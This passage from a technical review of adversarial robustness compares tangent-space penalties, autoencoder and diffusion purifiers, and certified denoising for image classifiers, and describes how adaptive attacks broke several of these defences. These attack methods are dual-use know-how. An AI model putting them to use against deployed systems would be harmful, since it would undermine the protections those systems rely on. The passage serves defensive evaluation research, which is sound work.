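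The two variants also differ when $f$ is curved. Suppose the data fill a ring-shaped region evenly and $f$ depends only on the angle around the ring. The score points inwards or outwards and the gradient of $f$ points around the ring, so TASERLight's penalty is zero. Full TASER still penalises $f$ because the Laplacian of $f$ varies. This means it also restrains curvature along the manifold, which makes it less purely a normal penalty than TASERLight.

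### Normal sensitivity near a sphere

Kozyra and Reinert tested the selectivity of TASERLight on noisy points around a sphere, where the true score and tangents are known. The sphere occupied the first 40 of 80 input coordinates, and the last 40 were close to zero for all the data. They trained a network to predict the sum of the sines of the first 40 coordinates. They then moved the inputs a distance of 0.5 in the last 40 coordinates and measured the gradient of the output there.

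TASERLight reduced the average normal part of the gradient from 0.827 to 0.055 without suppressing the tangent part, which went from 6.117 to 6.217. A strong Jacobian penalty shrank both parts, as did TASERLight at the highest strength tested. Each setting had only one training run.

The penalty worked as designed, but it would hardly hinder an attacker limited only by the size of the perturbation. If the average tangent and normal sensitivities are treated as components of one gradient, its length is 6.17 without the penalty and 6.22 with it. The normal component made up less than 2 percent of the squared length without the penalty, so reducing it could make little difference. The tangent sensitivity is unavoidable in this task because the quantity to predict changes along the sphere.

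### Corrupted data

In a larger comparison, Kozyra and Reinert trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on corrupted data. The classifiers recognised actions from the positions of body joints, distinguished two kinds of heartbeat, and classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The corruptions included position errors, recorded electrical noise and standard sets of image distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the corrupted data, averaged over three training runs.

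| Data | No penalty | Jacobian penalty | TNAR | TASERLight | TASER | TASER and Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body joints | 77.27 | 86.03 | 86.64 | 85.86 | 85.86 | 87.99 |
| Heartbeats | 71.13 | 76.75 | 70.16 | 79.24 | 79.90 | 79.46 |
| MNIST | 78.84 | 84.05 | 85.49 | 85.00 | 86.45 | 84.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.36 | 81.39 | 81.05 | 79.86 | 81.78 | 82.87 |
| Average | 75.15 | 82.06 | 80.84 | 82.49 | 83.50 | 83.70 |

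The uniform Jacobian penalty raises the average by 6.9 points, and TASER adds another 1.4. TNAR's average is low because of the heartbeat dataset, where it does worse than training without a penalty. On the other three datasets it averages 84.39 percent, close to TASER's 84.70. The comparison also puts TNAR at a disadvantage, because Kozyra and Reinert gave its tangent and normal searches the same radius, whereas Yu and colleagues had chosen radii that differed by factors of 5 and 10.

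TASER also helped when the sensor changed. Models predicted the content of tablets from their infrared spectra, and the test spectra came from a second instrument. The mean squared error on those spectra was 0.072 without a penalty, 0.076 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.062 with TASER.

To test whether the direction of the score matters, Kozyra and Reinert replaced each estimated score with a perpendicular vector of the same length and retrained the MNIST network. Accuracy on corrupted digits fell from 86.43 to 82.55 percent, still well above the 78.84 percent without a penalty. About half of TASER's gain on this dataset therefore does not depend on the score's direction, and may come from smoothing the network in general. This experiment used a single training run.

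### TASER under attack

Kozyra and Reinert also added TASER to five versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. The average of the two accuracies rose by 6.32 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.49 points. On AutoAttack, the stricter test, the mean gain was 7.0 points, from 21.6 to 28.7 percent.

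The penalty gave some protection even without adversarial training. An ordinary network had 0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and TASER raised this to 10.6 percent while clean accuracy fell from 77.88 to 70.92 percent.

The benefit disappears under the usual training conditions. Modern adversarial training relies on augmenting the data with mirrored and shifted copies of the images. Kozyra and Reinert repeated the experiment with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that, much like VAT, penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images.

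| Augmentation | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, with TASER | Clean, TRADES | Clean, with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| Mirroring | 28.7% | 30.0% | 72.3% | 65.4% |
| Mirroring and shifted crops | 34.4% | 25.7% | 74.1% | 61.9% |

Adding TASER to full augmentation lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points. The best result with TASER is 30.0 percent, below the 34.4 percent that TRADES reaches with augmentation alone. On this evidence, augmentation without TASER is the better choice.

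A likely reason is that the score model did not change when augmentation was added. A shifted crop has an artificial border, which can make it improbable under a model of ordinary photographs, so the score may point towards removing the border instead of towards the manifold of augmented images. Kozyra and Reinert suggest this mismatch as a possible explanation but did not retrain the score model to test it. In their comparison on corrupted data, they used augmentation in CIFAR-10 training but applied the penalty to the original images, and the problem did not appear.

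### Choosing adversarial examples by direction

Yi, Lai and Li's *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* proposes TART, a method that also uses tangent directions, in this case to choose which adversarial examples a network trains on. They argue that training on perturbations with a large normal component distorts the decision boundary and reduces clean accuracy. In each batch, TART computes an adversarial example for every image and projects the perturbation onto the image's estimated tangent directions. It then trains the network on the adversarial examples for the half of the batch with the largest tangent components, and on the clean images for the other half.

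On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.53 to 83.47 percent compared with standard adversarial training, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89 to 36.58 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 49.94 to 53.19 percent and robust accuracy stayed about the same. Training took 1.24 times as long.

Replacing any half of the adversarial examples with clean images would probably raise clean accuracy. The experiments on photographs did not test replacing a random half, so they cannot separate the effect of the tangents from the effect of having fewer adversarial examples. Better evidence comes from artificial data on a hemisphere with known tangents, where Yi and colleagues compared training on the quarter of adversarial examples with the largest tangent parts to training on the quarter with the smallest. Training on the largest tangent parts gave higher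 clean and robust accuracy in every setting. In one setting with 400 dimensions and four classes, clean accuracy was 94.1 percent compared with 84.5, and robust accuracy was 46.5 percent compared with 41.2.

Like TASER, TART does not combine well with data augmentation. It stores the tangents of every training image in advance, and these no longer apply once the image has been mirrored or cropped. Yi and colleagues therefore trained all their networks without augmentation, including those they compared with TART.

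They also measured how far ordinary adversarial perturbations point along the manifold. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the angle between the perturbation and the estimated tangent space averaged 74 degrees and ranged from 57 to 81. At 74 degrees, 7.6 percent of the perturbation's squared length is tangent. For a random perturbation the figure would be 4.2 percent, since the autoencoder supplied 128 tangents in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Attacks on this network favour tangent directions slightly, but most of each perturbation is normal to the manifold. If the gradient splits in the same proportions, a penalty that removed its tangent part completely would move the decision boundary about 4 percent further away, and about 19 percent for the image with the most tangent perturbation.

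## Projecting inputs onto a learned manifold

Contraction and tangent penalties change how a classifier responds to its input, whereas purification changes the input itself. An autoencoder or another generative model replaces the input with a nearby point that resembles the training data, and the classifier receives only the replacement. This should remove most of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which lies mostly in directions normal to the data manifold.

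### A linear projection

Suppose the data manifold is a flat plane through the origin, and let $P$ be the matrix that moves every point to the nearest point on the plane. A clean input $x$ is already on the plane, so $Px = x$. If an attacker adds $\delta = \delta_T + \delta_N$, the classifier receives

$$P(x + \delta) = x + \delta_T .$$

By the chain rule, the projection also changes the gradient of the classifier's margin from $g$ to $P^{\top} g$. A nearest-point projection is symmetric, so $P^{\top} g = Pg = g_T$. The projection therefore removes the normal part of the gradient and leaves the tangent part unchanged.

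In the earlier example, with a margin of 1, a tangent part of length 3 and a normal part of length 4, projection therefore increases the distance to the decision boundary from 0.20 to 0.33 without retraining. Tangent perturbations are still as effective as before.

A real purifier is a learned function $r$ with Jacobian $J_r(x)$, and the new gradient is $J_r(x)^{\top} g$, where $g$ is now the gradient at the purified point $r(x)$. Training makes $J_r$ small in normal directions but not zero. The purifier also alters clean inputs slightly, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

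A worse problem is that the purifier may return an input to the wrong place on the manifold. Suppose the data vary only along the first of two coordinates, and the network has learned

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + 2x_2,\; 0).$$

This function reconstructs every clean input perfectly, and its output is always on the manifold. But it turns a step normal to the manifold into a tangent step twice as long. A gradient of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 6)$, which has length 6.7, so adding the purifier reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.20 to 0.15 and makes the classifier less safe. Reconstruction error on clean data can't be used to detect this problem, because clean data contain no normal steps.

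### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

Gu and Rigazio ran an early test of purification in 2014, before they turned to the Deep Contractive Network. They trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers to map adversarial digits back to the originals and clean digits to themselves. They trained it on adversarial digits made from the MNIST training set and tested it on new ones made from the test set.

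Without the autoencoder, the classifiers got almost all of these digits wrong. With it, the error fell to between 2.2 and 2.7 percent, close to the error on clean digits. The autoencoder also worked on adversarial digits made for other classifiers, though less well, with errors of up to 9.2 percent. A denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduced the error to between 4.9 and 11.5 percent.

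Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. The table gives the error on the old adversarial digits after purification, and the average distortion a new attack needed without and with the autoencoder.

| Network | Error on old attack | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
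| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder with 400 features | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The combined system was easier to attack than the bare classifier in every case. For the convolutional network, the distortion needed for a successful attack fell by 60 percent.

Gu and Rigazio think the autoencoder has more "blind-spots" with respect to the classification task because it learned without any knowledge of that task. For the denoising autoencoder, which had the same weakness, they also suspect imperfect training. Both explanations fit the two-coordinate example. The autoencoder learned to undo one family of perturbations, and nothing in its training limited how it responded to others. Gu and Rigazio add that an attacker can always send the error signal back through a preprocessing step, and conclude that a defence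 has to train the whole system together.

### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on normal images. One detector rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error, which suggests that they are far from the manifold. A more sensitive detector compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction. A reformer then replaces every input that passes with its reconstruction.

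MagNet correctly classified more than 99 percent of adversarial MNIST digits for nine of the ten attacks tested when the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. Meng and Chen also reported that an attacker who knew both fooled the reformer every time. They then trained several autoencoders and picked one at random for each input, so that the attacker could not know which would be used. This raised accuracy from 0 to 80 percent under the strongest attack.

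Keeping MagNet's autoencoders secret gave little protection. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own autoencoders and found that adversarial examples that fooled these usually fooled MagNet too. Their attack succeeded on 99 percent of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images, while the average L2 distortion rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Autoencoders trained on the same digits learn similar functions with similar weaknesses, unlike ciphers with different keys, whose outputs are unrelated.

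They also broke APE-GAN, a purifier trained as the generator of a GAN. On one of their measures, the adversarial images were 4.3 away from the originals and the purified versions were 5.8 away, so the purifier had amplified the perturbation, as in the two-coordinate example.

PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. It goes through the image and replaces pixel values with more probable ones, within a small range around the original values. This step-by-step procedure gives an ordinary attack no useful derivative, but an adaptive attack can use the derivative of a simpler function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice is the identity function, because any purifier that preserves clean images returns them roughly unchanged. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, list PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10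 as 95 percent on clean images and 9 percent under an attack of this kind, with a budget of 8/255.

Defense-GAN applies projection most literally. Given an input $x$, it searches for the latent vector $z$ that minimises $\|g(z) - x\|^2$, where $g$ is the generator of a GAN trained on clean images, and passes $g(z)$ to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce. An attacker can still look for a generated image that the classifier gets wrong, and the latent attacks of Stutz and colleagues found such images on every dataset they tried. An attacker can also push the search towards an image of another class. Kumar and colleagues saw GAN reconstructions change class even without an attack.

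### Purification by diffusion

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. To do so it learns the score of the data at many noise levels, so it extends the denoising autoencoder from a single noise level to a whole range. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, uses such a model as a purifier. It first adds Gaussian noise to the input,

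$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\; x + \sqrt{1 - a}\; \epsilon ,$$

and then removes the noise step by step. In a typical setting for CIFAR-10, $a$ is about 0.9, and the standard deviation of the noise is about five times the largest change that an attacker may make to a pixel. The noise is supposed to drown the perturbation, and the denoising steps to restore a natural image. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the object itself may change.

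DiffPure was first reported to have a robust accuracy of 70.64 percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, better than most adversarially trained networks at the time. Later evaluations have repeatedly lowered this figure.

The first problem was that Nie and colleagues estimated the derivative with a numerical method that turned out to be inaccurate, because differentiating through dozens of denoising steps takes more memory than most hardware has. Lee and Kim instead differentiated a shortened version of the process with fewer, larger steps. Under otherwise the same attack, accuracy fell from 74.38 to 46.84 percent. *ADBM* (2024) repeated the evaluation with a larger classifier and reported 45.83 percent, compared with 71.29 percent originally and 51.13 percent in Lee and Kim's evaluation.

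The second problem was that DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker can only prepare for the average draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use, and most of the robustness disappeared. They also defeated a version that is random only while it adds noise, by giving the attacker just that noise. They conclude that diffusion purifiers mostly evade the best attack direction and are rather poor at removing perturbations.

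Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that perturbations computed by averaging over many noise draws had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for the noise actually drawn. When the noise was fixed and known, robust accuracy was 23.7 percent.

An attacker can often try again, so this test is reasonable even though a real attacker would not usually know the noise. If a perturbed image fools one purification in ten, a single test will usually count it as a success for the defence, but someone who submits it ten times has a 65 percent chance of fooling the defence at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates this risk.

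Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected both problems. They found errors in all the earlier software for computing exact derivatives, including a rounding error that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They purified each image ten times and counted it as robust only if the classifier got all ten copies right. They also tried a fairer defence, which takes a majority vote over the ten copies. The table gives the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

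| Evaluation | Conditions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Inaccurate derivatives | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Derivatives of a shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Improved derivatives, larger classifier | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei | Attacker knows the noise | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten purifications must be right | 17.19% |

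The rows are not strictly comparable, since the classifiers and diffusion models differ and several tests used only a few hundred images. But the last two rows share a classifier and an attack, so the gap between them shows how much the result depends on whether the attacker can resubmit. Kassis and colleagues note that a login system can block someone after a few attempts, while a spam filter usually cannot.

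They also give a theoretical reason for the collapse. The argument that purified images must be natural assumes that the learned score is correct, but a neural network estimates the score, and an attacker can choose inputs where the estimate is wrong. Their theorem confusingly describes the attack as changing the network's parameters, though the weights stay fixed. The result is essentially the chain rule again. An attack on the combined system goes through the purifier, so it can exploit the purifier's errors as well as the classifier's.

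### What purification does to a perturbation

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from their clean originals, whereas projection onto the manifold would be expected to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original grew from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of the added distance came from the random noise, which affected the result about 170 times as much as the perturbation did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purifiers seldom restore the original input and more often smooth perturbations into consistent directions.

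With the noise held fixed, purification shrank a cloud of perturbed copies of one image from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. The cloud ended up centred on a different image from the original, but usually one that the classifier still labelled correctly.

Liu and Wei derive the directions of this contraction for Gaussian data. A small step of size $h$ along the score multiplies a perturbation by

$$1 - \frac{h}{v}$$

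in a direction where the data have variance $v$. With $h = 0.009$, a normal direction of variance 0.01 shrinks to a tenth of its length, while a tangent direction of variance 1 keeps 99 percent. The diffusion models behaved similarly. Random perturbations shrank quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which suggests that the part that survived lay along the manifold.

Once the noise is known, the amount of contraction predicts most of the robustness that remains. A purifier that shrinks perturbations to 0.231 of their size leaves the classifier facing an attack a little under a quarter as strong. Liu and Wei used the smallest perturbations that fooled the classifier alone to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0 percent for this purifier, and measured 23.7. For a purifier that shrank perturbations to 0.281, they predicted 10.6 percent and measured 10.9. Their prediction was less accurate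 in a third case, at 40.9 percent against a measured 34.9. They measured contraction with random perturbations, which are mostly normal to the manifold, so they may have missed directions that shrink less and that an attacker would favour.

More noise gives more contraction. Raising the number of noising steps from 10 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 0.1 to 35.3 percent. But more noise also moves the centre further from the original image, and eventually into another class.

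### Purification and adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared diffusion purification with adversarial training under the same kind of attack, except that the adversarially trained networks for house numbers faced AutoAttack. They also designed a purifier that runs diffusion purification eight times with increasing noise. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. For adversarial training, it shows the best network they listed that was about the same size as the classifier used with the purifiers.

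| Data and budget | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.01 | 46.84 | 55.82 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size 0.5 | 86.14 | 79.45 | 83.59 |
| House numbers, 8/255 | 60.90 | 34.30 | 49.65 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 39.11 | 38.71 | 42.15 |

With larger networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 69.97 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 and 89.62 percent at an L2 size of 0.5, against 56.88 and 83.75 percent for Lee and Kim's purifier. Adversarial training was ahead in every comparison except on ImageNet, where purification had better robust and clean accuracy. The ImageNet result has not held up well. Using accurate derivatives, Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with two other classifiers and measured 29.69 and 32.81 percent under a majority vote, and 12.11 and 21.09 percent when every purification had to be right.

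Adversarial training and diffusion purification do not combine well either. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 69.03 percent by itself, but this fell to 58.24 percent with a diffusion purifier in front of it and to 52.97 percent with more noise. The network had learned to handle small perturbations of real images, and the purifier's outputs differed from those.

The gap has widened since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison was adversarially trained and has 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all competitive models on RobustBench, the standard public ranking, rely on adversarial training. Diffusion models contribute to that success by supplying extra training images. The same paper reports further gains from also using their internal features as a training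 signal.

Defenders of purification often point out that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together and limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change per pixel. Under this attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 0.78 percent accuracy. DiffPure kept about 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. Smooth changes resemble the natural variation of images more than pixel noise does, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them.

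### Randomness, cost and newer purifiers

Some researchers accept that the robustness comes mainly from randomness and try to improve the purification itself. Liu and colleagues train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, reshaped to look more like Gaussian noise, and report consistent gains. Their method loses one of the main advantages of purification, which is that it needs no adversarial examples.

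Another argument for purifying inputs with diffusion models is that attacking them takes too much computation. Every step of an attack has to run the whole purifier, usually many times to average over the noise. This is a real obstacle for some attackers, but also for evaluators. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its purifiers with approximate derivatives because exact ones are too demanding, and omits one competitor from the adaptive test because it is too slow. *NADD* (2026) describes the same difficulty for images.

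An attacker can simplify the gradient calculation by assuming that the purifier returns its input unchanged. This works for blurring or compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that the assumption describes a diffusion model poorly. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure had 81.45 percent accuracy under an attack that used this shortcut and 46.84 percent under one with better derivatives. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that a defence is not robust just because its gradients are hard to compute. Such attacks are also getting faster to run. Kassis and colleagues made their evaluation up to 41 times as fast by running purifications in parallel and stopping once an attack had succeeded. The defender, meanwhile, has to spend computation purifying every input, including the harmless ones.

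Purifiers that need less computation give little protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With image compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0 percent against attackers who did not know about it and 8.3 percent against those who did. With added noise as the defence, accuracy was 39.6 percent against attackers who did not know about it and 12.1 percent against those who did. Each figure comes from only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

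The strongest recent claim for purification comes from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which repeatedly adjusts the input towards a target that combines a denoiser's outputs at several noise levels. High noise gives a rough image with little trace of the attack, and low noise restores the details. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method reached 88.27 percent robust accuracy with two noise levels, compared with 65 to 66 percent for the adversarially trained networks. A version with an added model of typical adversarial perturbations reached 90.10 percent under the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero.

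These results suggest that purification outperforms adversarial training, but the evidence is limited. The 88.27 percent accuracy was measured against an attack that approximates the derivative with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas differentiated through the full process, the same method's accuracy fell to 71.09 percent, while the version with the perturbation model reached 87.50 percent. That test used 128 images, and the test with smooth changes used 64 images in each of three trials.

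MimicDiffusion, an earlier purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, reported a similarly high accuracy of 92.67 percent. Its evaluation had left out the derivative through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy was 25.78 percent with a majority vote and 2.73 percent when every purification had to be right. Wesego and Rooshenas checked for this problem by removing one operation that blocks derivatives, and their method stayed robust, but nobody else appears to have published an attack on the method yet.

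### Certified denoising

One use of denoising comes with a proof. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58.

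An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so $p$ would be low. Denoised smoothing passes the noisy image through a denoiser before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that an existing diffusion model can serve as the denoiser and give useful guarantees.

The proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one unknown function and relies only on the noise, whose distribution the defender controls, so the denoiser does not have to project inputs onto the manifold. A poor denoiser reduces $p$ and therefore the radius, but the guarantee still holds. It holds whether an attacker moves along the manifold or off it, and regardless of how accurately anyone can compute derivatives.

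The guarantee also covers only small perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74, three times the radius in the example. Smooth changes that people hardly notice can be larger still. Kassis and colleagues add that certifying a single input requires running thousands of noisy copies through the denoiser and the classifier.
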